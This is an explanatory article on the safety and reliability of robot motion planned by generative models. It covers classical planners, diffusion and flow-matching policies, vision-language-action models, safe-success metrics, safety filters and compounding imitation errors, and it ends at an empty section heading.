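# Safety and reliability of robot motion planned by generative models

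## Robot motion, learned planners and what counts as safe

Motion planning is the branch of robotics that deals with moving a robot from one place or posture to another without hitting anything. A factory arm, a drone and a self-driving car all need a trajectory, which is a timed sequence of robot states, such as joint angles or positions, sometimes with the commands that produce them. For decades engineers computed trajectories with algorithms that search a map of the robot's surroundings. Many research groups now use generative models instead, which are neural networks of the kind that also produces images and text. These models learn from recordings of robots in motion and produce similar trajectories. They have no built-in rule against collisions, so any assurance that the robot will not hurt someone has to come from an addition to the model or from a separate component.

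### Planning with a map

The planning problem took its formal shape in the 1970s. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, state it in terms of configurations. A configuration q is the list of numbers that fixes where every part of the robot is; for an arm, that means one angle per joint. Write R(q) for the region of space that the robot fills in configuration q, and O for the region that obstacles fill, which the planner takes as known. The free space is then

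C_free = {q : R(q) ∩ O = ∅},

the set of configurations in which robot and obstacles do not overlap. A planner has to find a continuous path inside C_free from a start configuration to a goal.

Graph search divides the space of configurations into a grid, marks each cell as free or blocked, and looks for a chain of free neighbouring cells. Dijkstra's algorithm works outward from the start, always taking next the cell with the shortest path from the start. A* adds an estimate of the remaining distance, which directs the search towards the goal. Both return the shortest path on the grid, provided that A*'s estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance. The difficulty is the size of the grid, which has about 780 billion cells for an arm with seven joints and 50 cells per joint.

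Planners that sample configurations at random don't need a grid. A rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT) starts from the robot's current configuration, picks a random configuration, finds the nearest point already in the tree and takes a short step from there towards the random one. The planner keeps the step only if it passes a collision check. A probabilistic roadmap (PRM) first samples many random configurations, discards those in collision, joins neighbours with collision-free segments and then searches the resulting graph for a path. Both methods are probabilistically complete, which means that if a path exists, the chance of failing to find one approaches zero as the number of samples grows. Neither is guaranteed to find a path with a finite number of samples, so an RRT that stops without finding one has not shown that none exists.

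Completeness concerns only whether the planner finds a path. The safety of that path depends on the collision check. The planner discards every point and segment that fails the check, so a bad sample only slows the planner down.

A path of this kind fixes where the robot goes but not when, so trajectory optimisation adds the timing. It starts from a rough path and adjusts it until the motion is smooth and dynamically feasible, meaning that the robot can carry it out given its motors, mass and joints. *Multi Graph Search for High-Dimensional Robot Motion Planning* (2026) lists CHOMP, STOMP and TrajOpt as well-known methods of this type. The result is optimal only near the starting guess, so engineers often run a sampling planner first and then an optimiser.

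All of this holds only relative to the map. If an obstacle is missing from O, a path through it passes the collision check and the robot drives into it. In a typical drone, according to Gammelli and colleagues, the three-dimensional map updates about twice a second while the planner runs about ten times a second, so even a working classical system plans about five times on the same map as it goes out of date.

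### Why learned planners spread

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that shows both the appeal of learned planners and the problem with them. Two red and three green blocks are placed at random on a table. A robot arm has to put the red blocks into a box while a person reaches in and takes the green ones.

To sort the blocks with classical tools, an engineer needs a program that turns camera images into block and hand positions, a geometric model of everything on the table, and a cost function whose minimum is a good sorting motion. This seems feasible for blocks. In another task from Römer and colleagues, the arm brings a fork of food to a person's mouth and withdraws it, and defining "carefully" in a formula is much harder. They instead recorded 50 demonstrations per task and trained a policy, a learned function from observations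 to actions. Its observations were joint angles and images from two cameras, and its actions were changes in joint angle and gripper opening. The policy used a diffusion model, which refines random noise into a motion. A second policy used flow matching, a related method.

*Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (Jang, Ancha and colleagues, 2026) compares classical and generative planners in a small table. Classical planners such as A* and RRT*, a refinement of RRT, satisfy safety constraints by construction, but someone has to design their cost functions, and they return only one plan. Generative planners need no cost function and can produce several plans for the same task, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, but their safety is only partial. Jang and colleagues use the table to position their own planner, and they base it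 on how the methods work, not on measurements, but few in the field would dispute its outline.

Vision-language-action models extend the approach by taking a spoken or written instruction as well as camera images, so that one network can cover many tasks. They are large policies built on models of images and text. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, point out that even policies trained on more than a million trajectories from dozens of robots still fail when a scene changes in mid-motion or an object is unfamiliar.

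The collision check disappears in the move from classical to learned planning. A sampling planner can propose invalid motions because a later step rejects them. A learned policy has no such step, and it represents neither the obstacle region O nor the free space C_free.

### The control stack

A policy does not drive the motors directly. In nearly all current systems it outputs position targets, and a stack of faster controllers turns those targets into force. Most policies also output an action chunk, a short sequence of future targets, so that the robot can carry out one chunk while the network computes the next. The typical rates, taken from Zhang and Deng, are these:

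| Part of the stack | Typical timing | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | 50–300 ms per run | Turns one observation into a chunk covering 0.5–2 s |
| Stream of targets | 5–50 per second | Hands the chunk on, one target at a time |
| Joint servo | up to 1,000 cycles per second | Turns position and velocity error into torque |
| Torque loop | faster than the servo | Sets the motor current |

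The arm in the sorting task fits this pattern. Its policy outputs a chunk of 16 actions of 33 ms each, and the arm carries out the first six before the policy produces a new chunk, so the policy produces about five chunks a second. The real arm in *SparkVLA* (2026) receives commands about 20 times a second, and the model updates its plan about four times a second. *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026) notes that some industrial arms need inputs on a strict deadline at least 500 times a second, which a policy cannot deliver unaided.

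Two hazards follow from this arrangement. One lies in the servo, which computes a torque roughly as

torque = K_p × (target position − actual position) + K_d × (target velocity − actual velocity),

with fixed gains K_p and K_d. If a forearm blocks the arm, the position error grows and the torque grows with it, until something yields or a limit trips. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a block that the arm should push from a person it should not.

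The other hazard is that no new camera image affects the arm's motion while it carries out a chunk. A hand that moves at one metre a second covers 20 cm in the fifth of a second between two chunks of the sorting policy, and 40 cm in the 400 ms between network runs that *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) gives for another policy. In the same benchmark, the vision-language-action model π0.5, at 100 actions a second, scored 0.929 in its usual setting and 0.490 when it had to execute whole chunks instead of re-planning more often. The score fell even though objects in that simulator do not move by themselves, so the policy did not face the physical deadline it would have beside a person.

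### Success, reliability and safe success

A robot's sorting run succeeds if the red blocks end up in the box, and the robot is reliable if it keeps succeeding across the conditions it will meet. The pick-and-place benchmark in *ROBOGATE* (2026) varies eight parameters of these conditions, including friction, the object's mass (from 0.05 to 2 kg), its size, its placement and the number of obstacles (up to five). One can define a policy's reliability as the share of parameter combinations in which it succeeds, weighted by how often each occurs in use. Ten successful runs with the same block in the same spot are weak evidence of reliability.

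Engineers define safety by a condition the robot must meet, and the states that meet it form the safe set. A rollout, or one complete run, is safe only if the robot stays in the safe set from start to finish. If the arm hits the person's hand and then fills the box, the run is successful but unsafe. An arm that does this every time is also reliable. In their survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) therefore do not accept reliability as evidence of safety unless it is tied to a particular hazard.

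Safe success joins the two requirements: the robot completes the task and breaks no safety constraint at any moment. *SafeStage* (2026) gives the formulas. Over N rollouts, let S_i be 1 if rollout i reaches its goal and V_i be 1 if it violates the safety condition. Then

success rate = (1/N) Σ S_i, violation rate = (1/N) Σ V_i, safe success rate = (1/N) Σ S_i(1 − V_i).

The safe success rate cannot be calculated from the success rate and the violation rate alone. Suppose 90 of 100 rollouts succeed and 20 contain a violation. The ten failures can account for at most ten of the violations, so the safe success rate lies between 70% and 80%, and finding the exact figure requires checking each rollout for both success and violations. The violation rate alone can also make a policy that rarely acts look safer than it is. *MANIGUARD* (2026) therefore separates safe rollouts in which the robot engaged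 with a task object from those that were only vacuously safe.

In simulation, robot policies often complete tasks unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored existing benchmark runs for safety without altering the tasks. Among tabletop policies, the fifteen that succeeded in more than 90% of rollouts still broke a safety clause in 18–28% of them. In simulated kitchens, 38–56% of successful rollouts were unsafe. Policies that succeeded more often were not reliably safer. One succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than another but was safe less often (72.0% against 77.4%).

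These percentages depend on what counts as a violation and mean little without the list of conditions. Where relevant to the task, Fan and colleagues counted contact above 200 newtons, a neighbouring object pushed by more than 5 mm, a carried object tilted beyond 15 degrees, and several other conditions. Their scenes contained no people. *SafeManip* (2026), which uses other safety properties and its own set of policies, reports an unsafe share of 3–27% in the same tabletop simulator and 29–42% in the kitchens. A yes-or-no verdict also treats a contact of 201 newtons the same as one of 500, so Fan and colleagues report a separate score for severity.

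### Two ways of protecting people

Where people are present, the safety condition usually takes one of two forms. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot before it can touch anyone. Power and force limiting allows contact, but only below the limits for pain and injury. Both appear in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, reports that the specification's content is now part of ISO 10218-2, the standard on industrial robot applications. However, ISO's page for the new edition of that standard (ISO, 2025) still describes the specification as a complement to it.

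Römer and colleagues combine the two modes in one formula. They compute reachable sets for the robot and the person, meaning all the space each could occupy within a given time, allowing for speed limits and measurement error. The robot is safe at time t if the two sets do not overlap, or if its kinetic energy is at or below a threshold T_safe. Under power and force limiting, the threshold depends on the body part at risk, the shape of the robot part that would strike it, and whether the body part could be clamped. Under speed and separation monitoring, the threshold is zero, so the robot must already be stationary wherever contact is possible. The sorting task falls under speed and separation monitoring. Taking a block from a person's hand requires power and force limiting, because the arm must come close enough to touch the person.

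Under this definition, the sorting policy without a safety mechanism succeeded in 77% of 30 rollouts but achieved safe success in none. On average, it violated the condition during two thirds of each run. A violation means that the arm was still moving while contact was possible, not necessarily that it hit anything. After 50 demonstrations, the policy still did not reliably stop for a hand. Römer and colleagues conclude more broadly that policies of this kind cannot learn safe behaviour around moving objects from demonstrations alone. Policies without a safety mechanism also had no safe successes in the other tasks, but all the evidence comes from one arm and small sets of demonstrations recorded for these tasks.

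### Where assurance can enter

An engineer who wants the sorting arm to be safe can act at six points. The earliest is training, where the engineer can record demonstrations in which the arm waits for the hand, or penalise unsafe motion afterwards. Fan and colleagues used penalties on one group of simulated tasks and raised the share of safe rollouts for π0.5 from 85.0% to 90.8%, which leaves about one rollout in eleven unsafe. During generation, an algorithm can push the unfinished trajectory away from the hand while the model refines it. Between the plan and the motors, a safety filter can check each proposed command and change or replace it if it could lead out of the safe set. Römer and colleagues run their filter a thousand times a second, far faster than the policy produces chunks.

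A monitor checks the policy's outputs and the task's progress for signs of failure. If it finds any, it halts the arm or calls an operator rather than correcting the commands. Testing is done before anyone relies on the robot, and it estimates how often the robot will fail under conditions like those of the test.

Kim and colleagues sort methods for making learned planners safer by the strength of their evidence, into formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical results. A filter can have a formal guarantee, given a model of the robot and a bound on how fast people move. Testing gives statistical support, and retraining usually gives only the empirical result that violations fell. None of this evidence automatically applies to the whole machine. If the policy, the filter and the monitor all get the position of a person's hand from one camera, all three fail when the hand is outside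 its view. Engineers therefore add an independent stop system with its own sensors, such as a laser scanner beside the table, that halts the robot whatever the policy outputs.

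## How generative models produce trajectories

Generative planners produce trajectories much as image generators produce pictures. Both start from an array of random numbers and change it in small learned steps until it resembles the training data. To intervene during this process, an engineer has to know what the unfinished array contains and what each step does to it.

### The trajectory as an array

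Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, arrange a trajectory in two rows with one column for each moment:

x = [ s_0 s_1 … s_T ; a_0 a_1 … a_T ],

where s_t is the robot's state at time step t and a_t is the command at that step. If the state of a seven-joint arm consists of the angle and velocity of each joint, a column holds 14 state numbers and seven commands, and 100 time steps make 2,100 numbers. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Flow Matching*, leave out the commands and generate states alone. Most policies do the reverse and generate only commands, in chunks.

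The array does not guarantee that its numbers are consistent. The joint velocity in one column may not lead to the angle in the next, and how well they match depends on how well the model has learned. *FlowMP* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) therefore generates positions, velocities and accelerations together, and reports smoother motion and more successful plans than the planners it was compared with. Smoothness helps with dynamic feasibility, but a smooth trajectory can still collide with a person.

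A model that generates a trajectory by refining a sample in steps uses two time variables. Robot time, t, indexes the moments of the physical motion, and generation time, k, indexes the refinement steps. Each refinement step changes the whole trajectory, from the first moment of the motion to the last. The robot never executes the partly refined trajectories, so they do not represent its earlier positions.

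### Diffusion

A diffusion model learns to remove noise that the training procedure has added to the demonstrations. Write x^0 for a recorded trajectory. The procedure adds a little random noise at each of K steps:

x^k = √(1 − β_k) x^(k−1) + √β_k z,

where z is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution and β_k, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of it goes in. This is the form in *Diffused Task-Agnostic Milestone Planner* (2023). Sums of normal noise are again normal, so one can jump straight to any noise level, as *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024) does:

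x^k = √ᾱ_k x^0 + √(1 − ᾱ_k) ε, with ᾱ_k = (1 − β_1)(1 − β_2)…(1 − β_k).

Early in the noising process, ᾱ_k is close to 1 and the trajectory is almost intact. When ᾱ_k has fallen to 0.01, each number in the trajectory is a tenth of its original value plus noise with a standard deviation of nearly 1.

To train the network ε_θ, the procedure picks a demonstration, a noise level k and a noise array ε, and computes x^k. The network receives x^k, k and, in a policy, the robot's current observation o, and has to say which noise went in. The training loss is the mean squared error of that guess:

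L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x^k, k, o)‖².

Generation runs the other way. It begins with an array x^K of pure noise and repeats

x^(k−1) = α (x^k − γ ε_θ(x^k, k, o) + z)

until k reaches 0. The numbers α and γ and the size of the fresh noise z follow a schedule fixed in advance. Each pass subtracts part of the predicted noise and adds back a smaller random disturbance.

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) explains why this works by comparing it with gradient descent. The predicted noise approximates the direction in which the density of the demonstrations falls fastest, so subtracting it moves the array towards motions like those demonstrated. The formula does not include distance to obstacles, so if the samples avoid a table edge, it is because the demonstrations did.

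### Flow matching

Flow matching replaces the many small noising steps with a straight line from noise to data. Three groups of researchers proposed it in 2022, and *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) lists uses from images and speech to proteins and robotics. Let s run from 0 (noise) to 1 (data), and let x_1 now be the recorded trajectory. The point on the line at s is

x_s = (1 − s) ε + s x_1.

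Its velocity, the rate at which x_s changes with s, is x_1 − ε at every point of the line. A network v_θ learns to predict this velocity from the noisy array and the observation:

L = E ‖v_θ(x_s, s, o) − (x_1 − ε)‖².

To generate a trajectory, one draws noise and follows the learned velocity in steps of size δ:

x_(s+δ) = x_s + δ v_θ(x_s, s, o).

This is Euler's method for solving a differential equation. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps, so δ is 0.1. The paper gives the target velocity as ε − x_1, but its integration rule requires the opposite sign, x_1 − ε, which Nguyen and colleagues use.

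The starting noise is the only source of randomness, so the same noise and observation always give the same trajectory. This helps engineers reproduce failures.

During training, many lines leading to different demonstrations pass close to any given noisy point. The network's input doesn't identify which line the point came from, so the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average velocity of all of them. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) defines the ideal velocity field as this average. So flow matching also learns averages, and it isn't obvious why its samples are not averages of the demonstrations.

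### Passing an obstacle on the left or the right

Suppose a robot drives past an obstacle that extends 0.5 metres to either side of its centre. In half of the demonstrations the operator passes one metre to the left of the centre, and in the other half one metre to the right. Let y be the robot's sideways position, in metres from the centre, when it draws level with the obstacle, so that y is −1 or 1 in every recording.

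An ordinary regression model outputs one number c for this situation. Its expected squared error is

½(c + 1)² + ½(c − 1)² = c² + 1,

which is smallest at c = 0. Every demonstration was safe, and the model with the lowest possible error drives into the middle of the obstacle.

With flow matching, the ideal velocity for this example has an exact formula:

v(y, s) = ( tanh( s y / (1 − s)² ) − y ) / (1 − s).

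The tanh term, which always lies between −1 and 1, is the average side of the demonstrations whose lines pass through the point y. At s = 0 the point is pure noise and carries no information about the side, so the term is zero and the velocity leads towards the centre, as the regression does. As s grows, a point slightly to the right becomes much more likely to have come from a right-hand demonstration, and the term approaches 1. A sample that starts at y = 0.5 drifts inwards to 0.35 in the first four of ten steps, then turns outwards and ends at 1.00. One that starts at −0.5 ends at −1.00.

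The averages do no harm here because they change as the sample moves. That requires enough steps, as one can compute from the same formula:

| Integration steps | Samples that end inside the obstacle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.01% |

A single step follows only the first velocity, so every sample lands at the centre. These figures assume a perfectly learned velocity field, and a trained network adds errors. The figures also depend on the obstacle's width, but the pattern explains why speeding up a generative planner takes more than reducing the number of steps.

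The samples split evenly between left and right because the demonstrations did. If 90% of the operators had passed on the left, about 90% of the samples would too, regardless of which side has more room, unless the observation shows the difference and the model has learned to respond to it.

Chi and colleagues found the same behaviour in a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and can go round the block either way. Their diffusion model went left and right about equally often and kept to one side throughout a run. Two older methods favoured one side. A third switched between sides because it drew each action separately, so successive actions could come from different routes. Generating a whole sequence of actions at once avoids this switching.

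### Diffuser and Diffusion Policy

Diffuser, the planner that Janner and colleagues published in 2022, is one of two systems that introduced most of the methods robot policies now share. It denoises all the states and actions in a plan together instead of generating them in order from the present, because the right next move often depends on where the robot has to end up. Each denoising step uses only nearby timesteps to make neighbouring parts of the plan consistent, and repeated steps spread this consistency along the whole trajectory.

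To fix the start and the goal, Diffuser overwrites the state in the first column with the robot's actual state and the state in the last column with the goal after every denoising step. Image models fill in missing parts of a picture the same way, a technique called inpainting. The trajectory matches the fixed start and goal exactly, but the model generates everything between them, and in the simulated mazes that Janner and colleagues used, no entry of the array describes a wall.

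In these mazes Diffuser scored 119.5 on average, on a scale where 100 matches a reference expert, while the best learned method it was compared with scored 47.0. When the goal changed from run to run, Diffuser scored 129.4 and the other method fell to 16.9. Diffuser could also join pieces of different demonstrations. After training only on straight paths, it produced V-shaped ones by switching from one line to another where they crossed. This helps with planning but complicates safety, since a sample can combine familiar pieces into a route that appears in no demonstration. Janner and colleagues also steered the samples with the gradient of a reward, and later work applies this idea to collision costs.

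Diffusion Policy followed in 2023 and dropped the states from the array, so its model generates only actions and takes camera images as an input. The image encoder therefore runs once per chunk of actions, regardless of the number of denoising steps, which makes the method fast enough for a real arm. The robot carries out part of each chunk before the policy replans, as the sorting arm of Römer and colleagues does.

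A robot that executes too few actions before replanning loses the consistency of a long sequence and can get stuck in pauses it has copied from the demonstrations, while one that executes too many reacts late. Chi and colleagues found eight actions best for most of their tasks. On 15 tasks, they report an average improvement of 46.9% in success rate over earlier methods. In the physical version of the block task, the policy learned from 136 demonstrations and succeeded in 95% of runs, compared with 20% for the best variant of one older method and 0% for the other. They did not measure contact with things the robot should have avoided.

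### Vision-language-action models

Diffusion Policy learns each task from scratch, while vision-language-action models start from a network already trained on images and text from the internet. Early examples such as Google's RT-2 wrote out actions one token at a time, as if they were words. Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) point out in *SmolVLA* that this is slow and splits continuous motion into coarse steps.

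Black and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence built π0 by attaching a flow-matching generator to PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with three billion parameters. PaliGemma takes in two or three camera images and an instruction. The generator, called the "action expert", is a smaller network with 300 million parameters that takes in the joint angles and the noisy actions and computes the flow-matching velocity. It draws on PaliGemma's internal representation of the scene through attention, the mechanism by which such networks combine information from different inputs. π0 outputs actions in chunks of 50, and at up to 50 actions a second, each chunk lasts at least one second.

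Splitting the work between a large model and a small network limits the computation needed to generate a trajectory. The large model processes the images and the instruction once, and the system stores the intermediate results, so only the small network has to run at each of the ten integration steps.

SmolVLA, from the open-source company Hugging Face and its partners, shrinks the design so that it runs on consumer hardware. Shukor and colleagues use only the first half of the layers of a vision-language model with about 500 million parameters, and they reduce each camera image to 64 tokens, the units of input the model processes. They report performance comparable to that of models ten times larger, based on their own comparison on tasks they chose.

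The models of 2026 have kept this structure, as far as published designs show. *SmolVLA-MoE* (2026) extends SmolVLA with a sparse mixture of experts, a network that runs only some of its parts for each input, so that one model can cover many tasks with little computation. Benchmarks such as LIBERO-RIG and SafeVLA-Bench test π0.5, the 2025 successor to π0. *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling* (2026) studies a newer kind of model, the world-action model, which predicts both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. Predicting the scene could in principle reveal a coming collision, but it does not ensure that the robot avoids it.

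It is hard to say which of these systems is strongest. Shukor and colleagues complained in 2025 that much of the influential progress was proprietary and that many developers released a model's weights but not the details of its training. Those details matter at least as much for safety as knowing which system is strongest, because the training data determine which motions a model can produce.

### How long generation takes

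The time to produce a chunk is roughly the time to process the observation plus the number of generation steps times the time per step. Chi and colleagues trained their model with 100 denoising steps but used a sampling method called DDIM to generate with only ten, which took 0.1 seconds per chunk on a consumer graphics card. All 100 steps might have taken close to a second, too long for an arm that has to respond to what its cameras show.

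Jang and colleagues measure a planner's work by the number of intermediate states it computes. A planner that refines H time steps over K generation steps computes H × K of these states in every control cycle, and the robot carries out only a few of the final ones. A graphics card handles the H time steps in parallel, so the delay depends mostly on K.

Several methods reduce the time needed to generate a plan. Diffuser was slow, so Janner and colleagues started from the previous plan, added a little noise and removed it again. This took a tenth of the usual steps, with little loss of performance. Flow matching usually needs fewer steps than diffusion because its training paths are straight. The generated paths still curve where training paths cross, as the one that started at y = 0.5 did. Consistency training teaches the network to give the same end point from anywhere along a path, so one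 step can be enough. Dai and colleagues mention a policy of this type that generates actions in a single step.

Streaming planners change how generation time relates to robot time. In SafeStreamingFlow, a planner by Jang and colleagues, the two coincide, so each integration step yields the next state for the robot to reach. The planner runs the network once per physical step and can take in a new measurement each time. It also includes a safety filter.

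Asynchronous execution lets the arm keep moving during generation, but it does not make generation faster. In SmolVLA's version, the robot executes a queue of actions while the policy, possibly on another computer, generates the next chunk. If generation takes 0.1 seconds and the robot executes 50 actions a second, the first five actions of a new chunk are out of date when it arrives, and the rest are based on an image that is already 0.1 seconds old. The new chunk may also start from a different position than the one the arm has reached. Real-time chunking methods, which *FluentAct* (2026) covers for vision-language-action models, address this mismatch by generating the new chunk as a continuation of the actions the robot is already executing.

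When a robot must respond to a person beside it, generating a new chunk of actions often adds less delay than finishing the current one. At ten actions per second, the command rate in the physical block task, a chunk of eight actions lasts 0.8 seconds, and 0.1 seconds of generation raises the longest wait for a response to 0.9 seconds. Only more frequent replanning shortens the chunk's share of the delay, and it reduces the consistency that made chunks attractive.

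Chi and colleagues found that their policy kept its full performance in simulation with a delay of up to four time steps. In the tasks they tested, objects mostly stay put until the robot moves them, so the result does not show how much delay is acceptable when a robot responds to a moving hand.

### What the training data contain

A generative planner can only be as varied as its recordings, and the amounts differ greatly:

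| System | Training data |
|---|---|
| Diffuser, block stacking | 10,000 simulated trajectories from a classical planner |
| Diffusion Policy, physical tasks | 90 to 250 human demonstrations per task |
| π0 | About 10,000 hours from seven robot set-ups and 68 tasks, plus the open OXE collection from 22 robots |
| SmolVLA | 22,900 recordings, or 10.6 million frames, from 481 community datasets |

Open X-Embodiment (OXE) pools recordings from many kinds of robot. SmolVLA's datasets vary in quality and come from volunteers and small laboratories using inexpensive arms. Shukor and colleagues found that some recordings had instructions as vague as "Hold" or "Up" and others had none, so they had another model write new descriptions from sample frames.

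Developers often train in two stages. Black and colleagues first use the broad mixture of data, then a smaller, carefully selected set for the task at hand. They include the first stage because good demonstrations rarely contain mistakes, so a model trained only on them has few examples of recovery to learn from. The broader data include some recoveries, but only from errors that operators happened to make, such as dropping a shirt, so they are not a systematic record of hazards.

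Near-misses and people stepping into the robot's path are likely to be rarer still. An operator recording a demonstration is trying to complete a task, and will usually stop or discard the recording if someone gets in the way. Filming a near-miss on purpose means putting a person close to a moving arm. Römer and colleagues add that existing datasets come from robots without a safety mechanism, so they do not show what the scene looks like after a safety filter pushes the arm off course.

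Routine data cleaning may remove some of the few demonstrations in which a robot waits for a person, such as an arm pausing until a hand leaves the table. Chi and colleagues mention that developers commonly delete idle actions, where the robot stands still, because older policies learned to freeze at those points. Chi and colleagues kept the pauses in their block task, which needed them, and their policy handled them.

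Adding more recordings does not solve the problem by itself, because the training loss averages over all of them. If one recording in 10,000 shows a person stepping in, and all are of similar length, such recordings supply about 0.01% of the training examples. A network can learn almost nothing from them and still reach a very low loss.

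## How generated trajectories go wrong

A generative planner is trained only to produce samples that resemble the demonstrations. Most failures of generated trajectories happen because of this, or because the robot acts on the samples for many steps in a row.

### What the loss leaves out

Suppose every demonstration passes 3 cm from a glass. A model that errs by 3 cm towards the glass knocks it over, and one that errs by 3 cm the other way does no harm, but both errors add the same amount to the squared loss. Training therefore does not favour the safer error. Fan and colleagues suggest this as one reason why some policies in their simulations completed tasks unsafely. The policies are trained to reduce the error in actions or end points, and the loss does not include contact force, the push on a neighbouring object or the tilt of a carried cup. The benchmarks' success tests often leave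 these out too.

The model has no way to mark a motion as forbidden. If the arm crosses an empty patch of table in most of the training recordings, the model is still likely to generate that crossing when a person's hand is resting there, unless the recordings include enough cases where a hand changed the arm's motion.

Sampling adds a small risk even with a perfectly learned velocity field. In the example of passing an obstacle on either side, ten integration steps put 0.01% of samples inside the obstacle. The sorting arm draws about five chunks a second, or 18,000 an hour. If every chunk involved a similar choice, nearly two an hour would lead into an obstacle.

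### Small errors that grow

A robot policy's errors can compound because each action affects what the policy observes next. If an action leaves the arm a centimetre off the demonstrated path, the next image differs slightly from the training data, the next action is likely to be a little worse, and the arm drifts into out-of-distribution states, which are unlike anything in the data. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, note that recent policies can often handle a brief departure from the training data, but that several unfamiliar observations in a row are likely to cause errors the policy cannot recover from.

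Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classical result on this growth, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let a task last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Let ε be the probability that the learned policy π picks a different action from the expert π*, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

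J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the policy visits the same states as the expert, so the chance that it makes a mistake within T steps is at most Tε. After that mistake, each remaining step adds at most 1 to the loss, for a total of at most T. The expected added loss is therefore at most T²ε.

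The bound covers the worst case, in which the robot never recovers from a mistake, and in some tasks the cost does grow this fast. It grows more slowly when mistakes are recoverable. If one wrong action adds at most u to the cost of the rest of the task, assuming the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTε. In this second bound, however, ε is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, and that rate cannot be measured from the demonstrations.

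A simpler calculation assumes that errors are independent and have the same probability p at every step, so the chance of at least one error in T steps is 1 − (1 − p)^T. For p = 0.1% and T = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The sorting arm carries out about 30 actions a second, so 1,000 steps take it about 33 seconds. Keeping the chance below 1% over the same period would require an error rate of about 0.001% per step.

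How much such errors matter depends on recovery. With the same 0.1% error rate, the expected number of steps off course is:

| Length of task | Robot recovers at once | Robot never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 steps | 1 | 368 |

Making the task ten times longer multiplies the damage by ten if the robot recovers and by about 75 if it does not. The second figure is not far from the hundredfold growth of T². At 1,000 steps, T²ε equals 1,000, the most damage possible, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

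Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger to reduce this growth in errors. The policy runs, an expert labels the states it reached with the correct actions, and the policy trains again on the old and new data together. They tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a crash harms nobody. A robot controlled by an unfinished policy cannot be left to make mistakes this way beside a person.

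Counting mistakes works when the policy picks from a short list of actions, but a policy that outputs joint angles almost never matches the expert exactly, so ε would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore compares the size of the errors. It proves that even when disturbances die out exponentially by themselves and the expert's actions vary smoothly with the state, there are tasks on which any smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in execution than the error achievable on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The proof uses two systems that fit the recordings equally well. A policy that imitates the expert well makes one of the two unstable.

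This too is a worst case, and current robot policies partly avoid it because they sample from several possible actions or commit to chunks of actions. In a simulation of one of the hard systems, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than plain regression, and executing chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error further. Sending no command still did better in the end than any learned policy, because the system settled by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that sufficiently varied demonstrations limit error growth, and that in unstable systems no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential growth. For discrete actions, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites work in which a different loss can remove the error's dependence on task length.

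### Successive chunks that disagree

Chunks reduce the growth of errors but allow another kind of error, in which successive chunks follow different routes. In the obstacle example, the obstacle extends 0.5 metres to either side of its centre, and the operators pass one metre to the left or right of the centre. Suppose the robot approaches in three chunks, each moving it a third of a metre sideways, and the policy chooses the side at random each time. Only left-left-left and right-right-right clear the obstacle. The other six sequences end a third of a metre from the centre, inside the obstacle, although each chunk on its own resembles part of a safe demonstration.

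In practice the draws are not independent. After one chunk to the left, the robot is in a position that only the left-hand demonstrations reached, so the policy usually continues left, as the diffusion policy of Chi and colleagues did. The risk of switching sides is greatest early on, while the two sets of demonstrations still overlap. The doctoral dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) treats inconsistency between chunks as a warning sign that a monitor can detect.

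### Plans the robot cannot follow

Because a generated trajectory is only an array of numbers, it can require a motion beyond the robot's motors. Acceleration at time t depends on three neighbouring positions:

a_t = (x_(t−1) − 2x_t + x_(t+1)) / Δt².

If the middle of three consecutive positions is wrong by 5 mm and the positions are 33 ms apart, the acceleration computed from them is wrong by about 9 m/s², nearly that of gravity. With positions 10 ms apart, the same 5 mm gives an error of 100 m/s². An arm that cannot accelerate that fast lags behind the plan and cuts corners, so it follows a path that nobody has checked for collisions, even if the planned path was free of them.

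A plan can also include a position the arm cannot reach. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) lists actions beyond the arm's physical workspace among the main causes of the failures it analyses, along with objects at the edge of the camera's view and views blocked by the robot itself. Excessive torque seems to be rarer, at least in simulation. Fan and colleagues checked joint torque against a limit of 87 newton-metres and found no violations, but this may be only because the simulated motors cannot exceed the limit.

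### Chunks that go out of date

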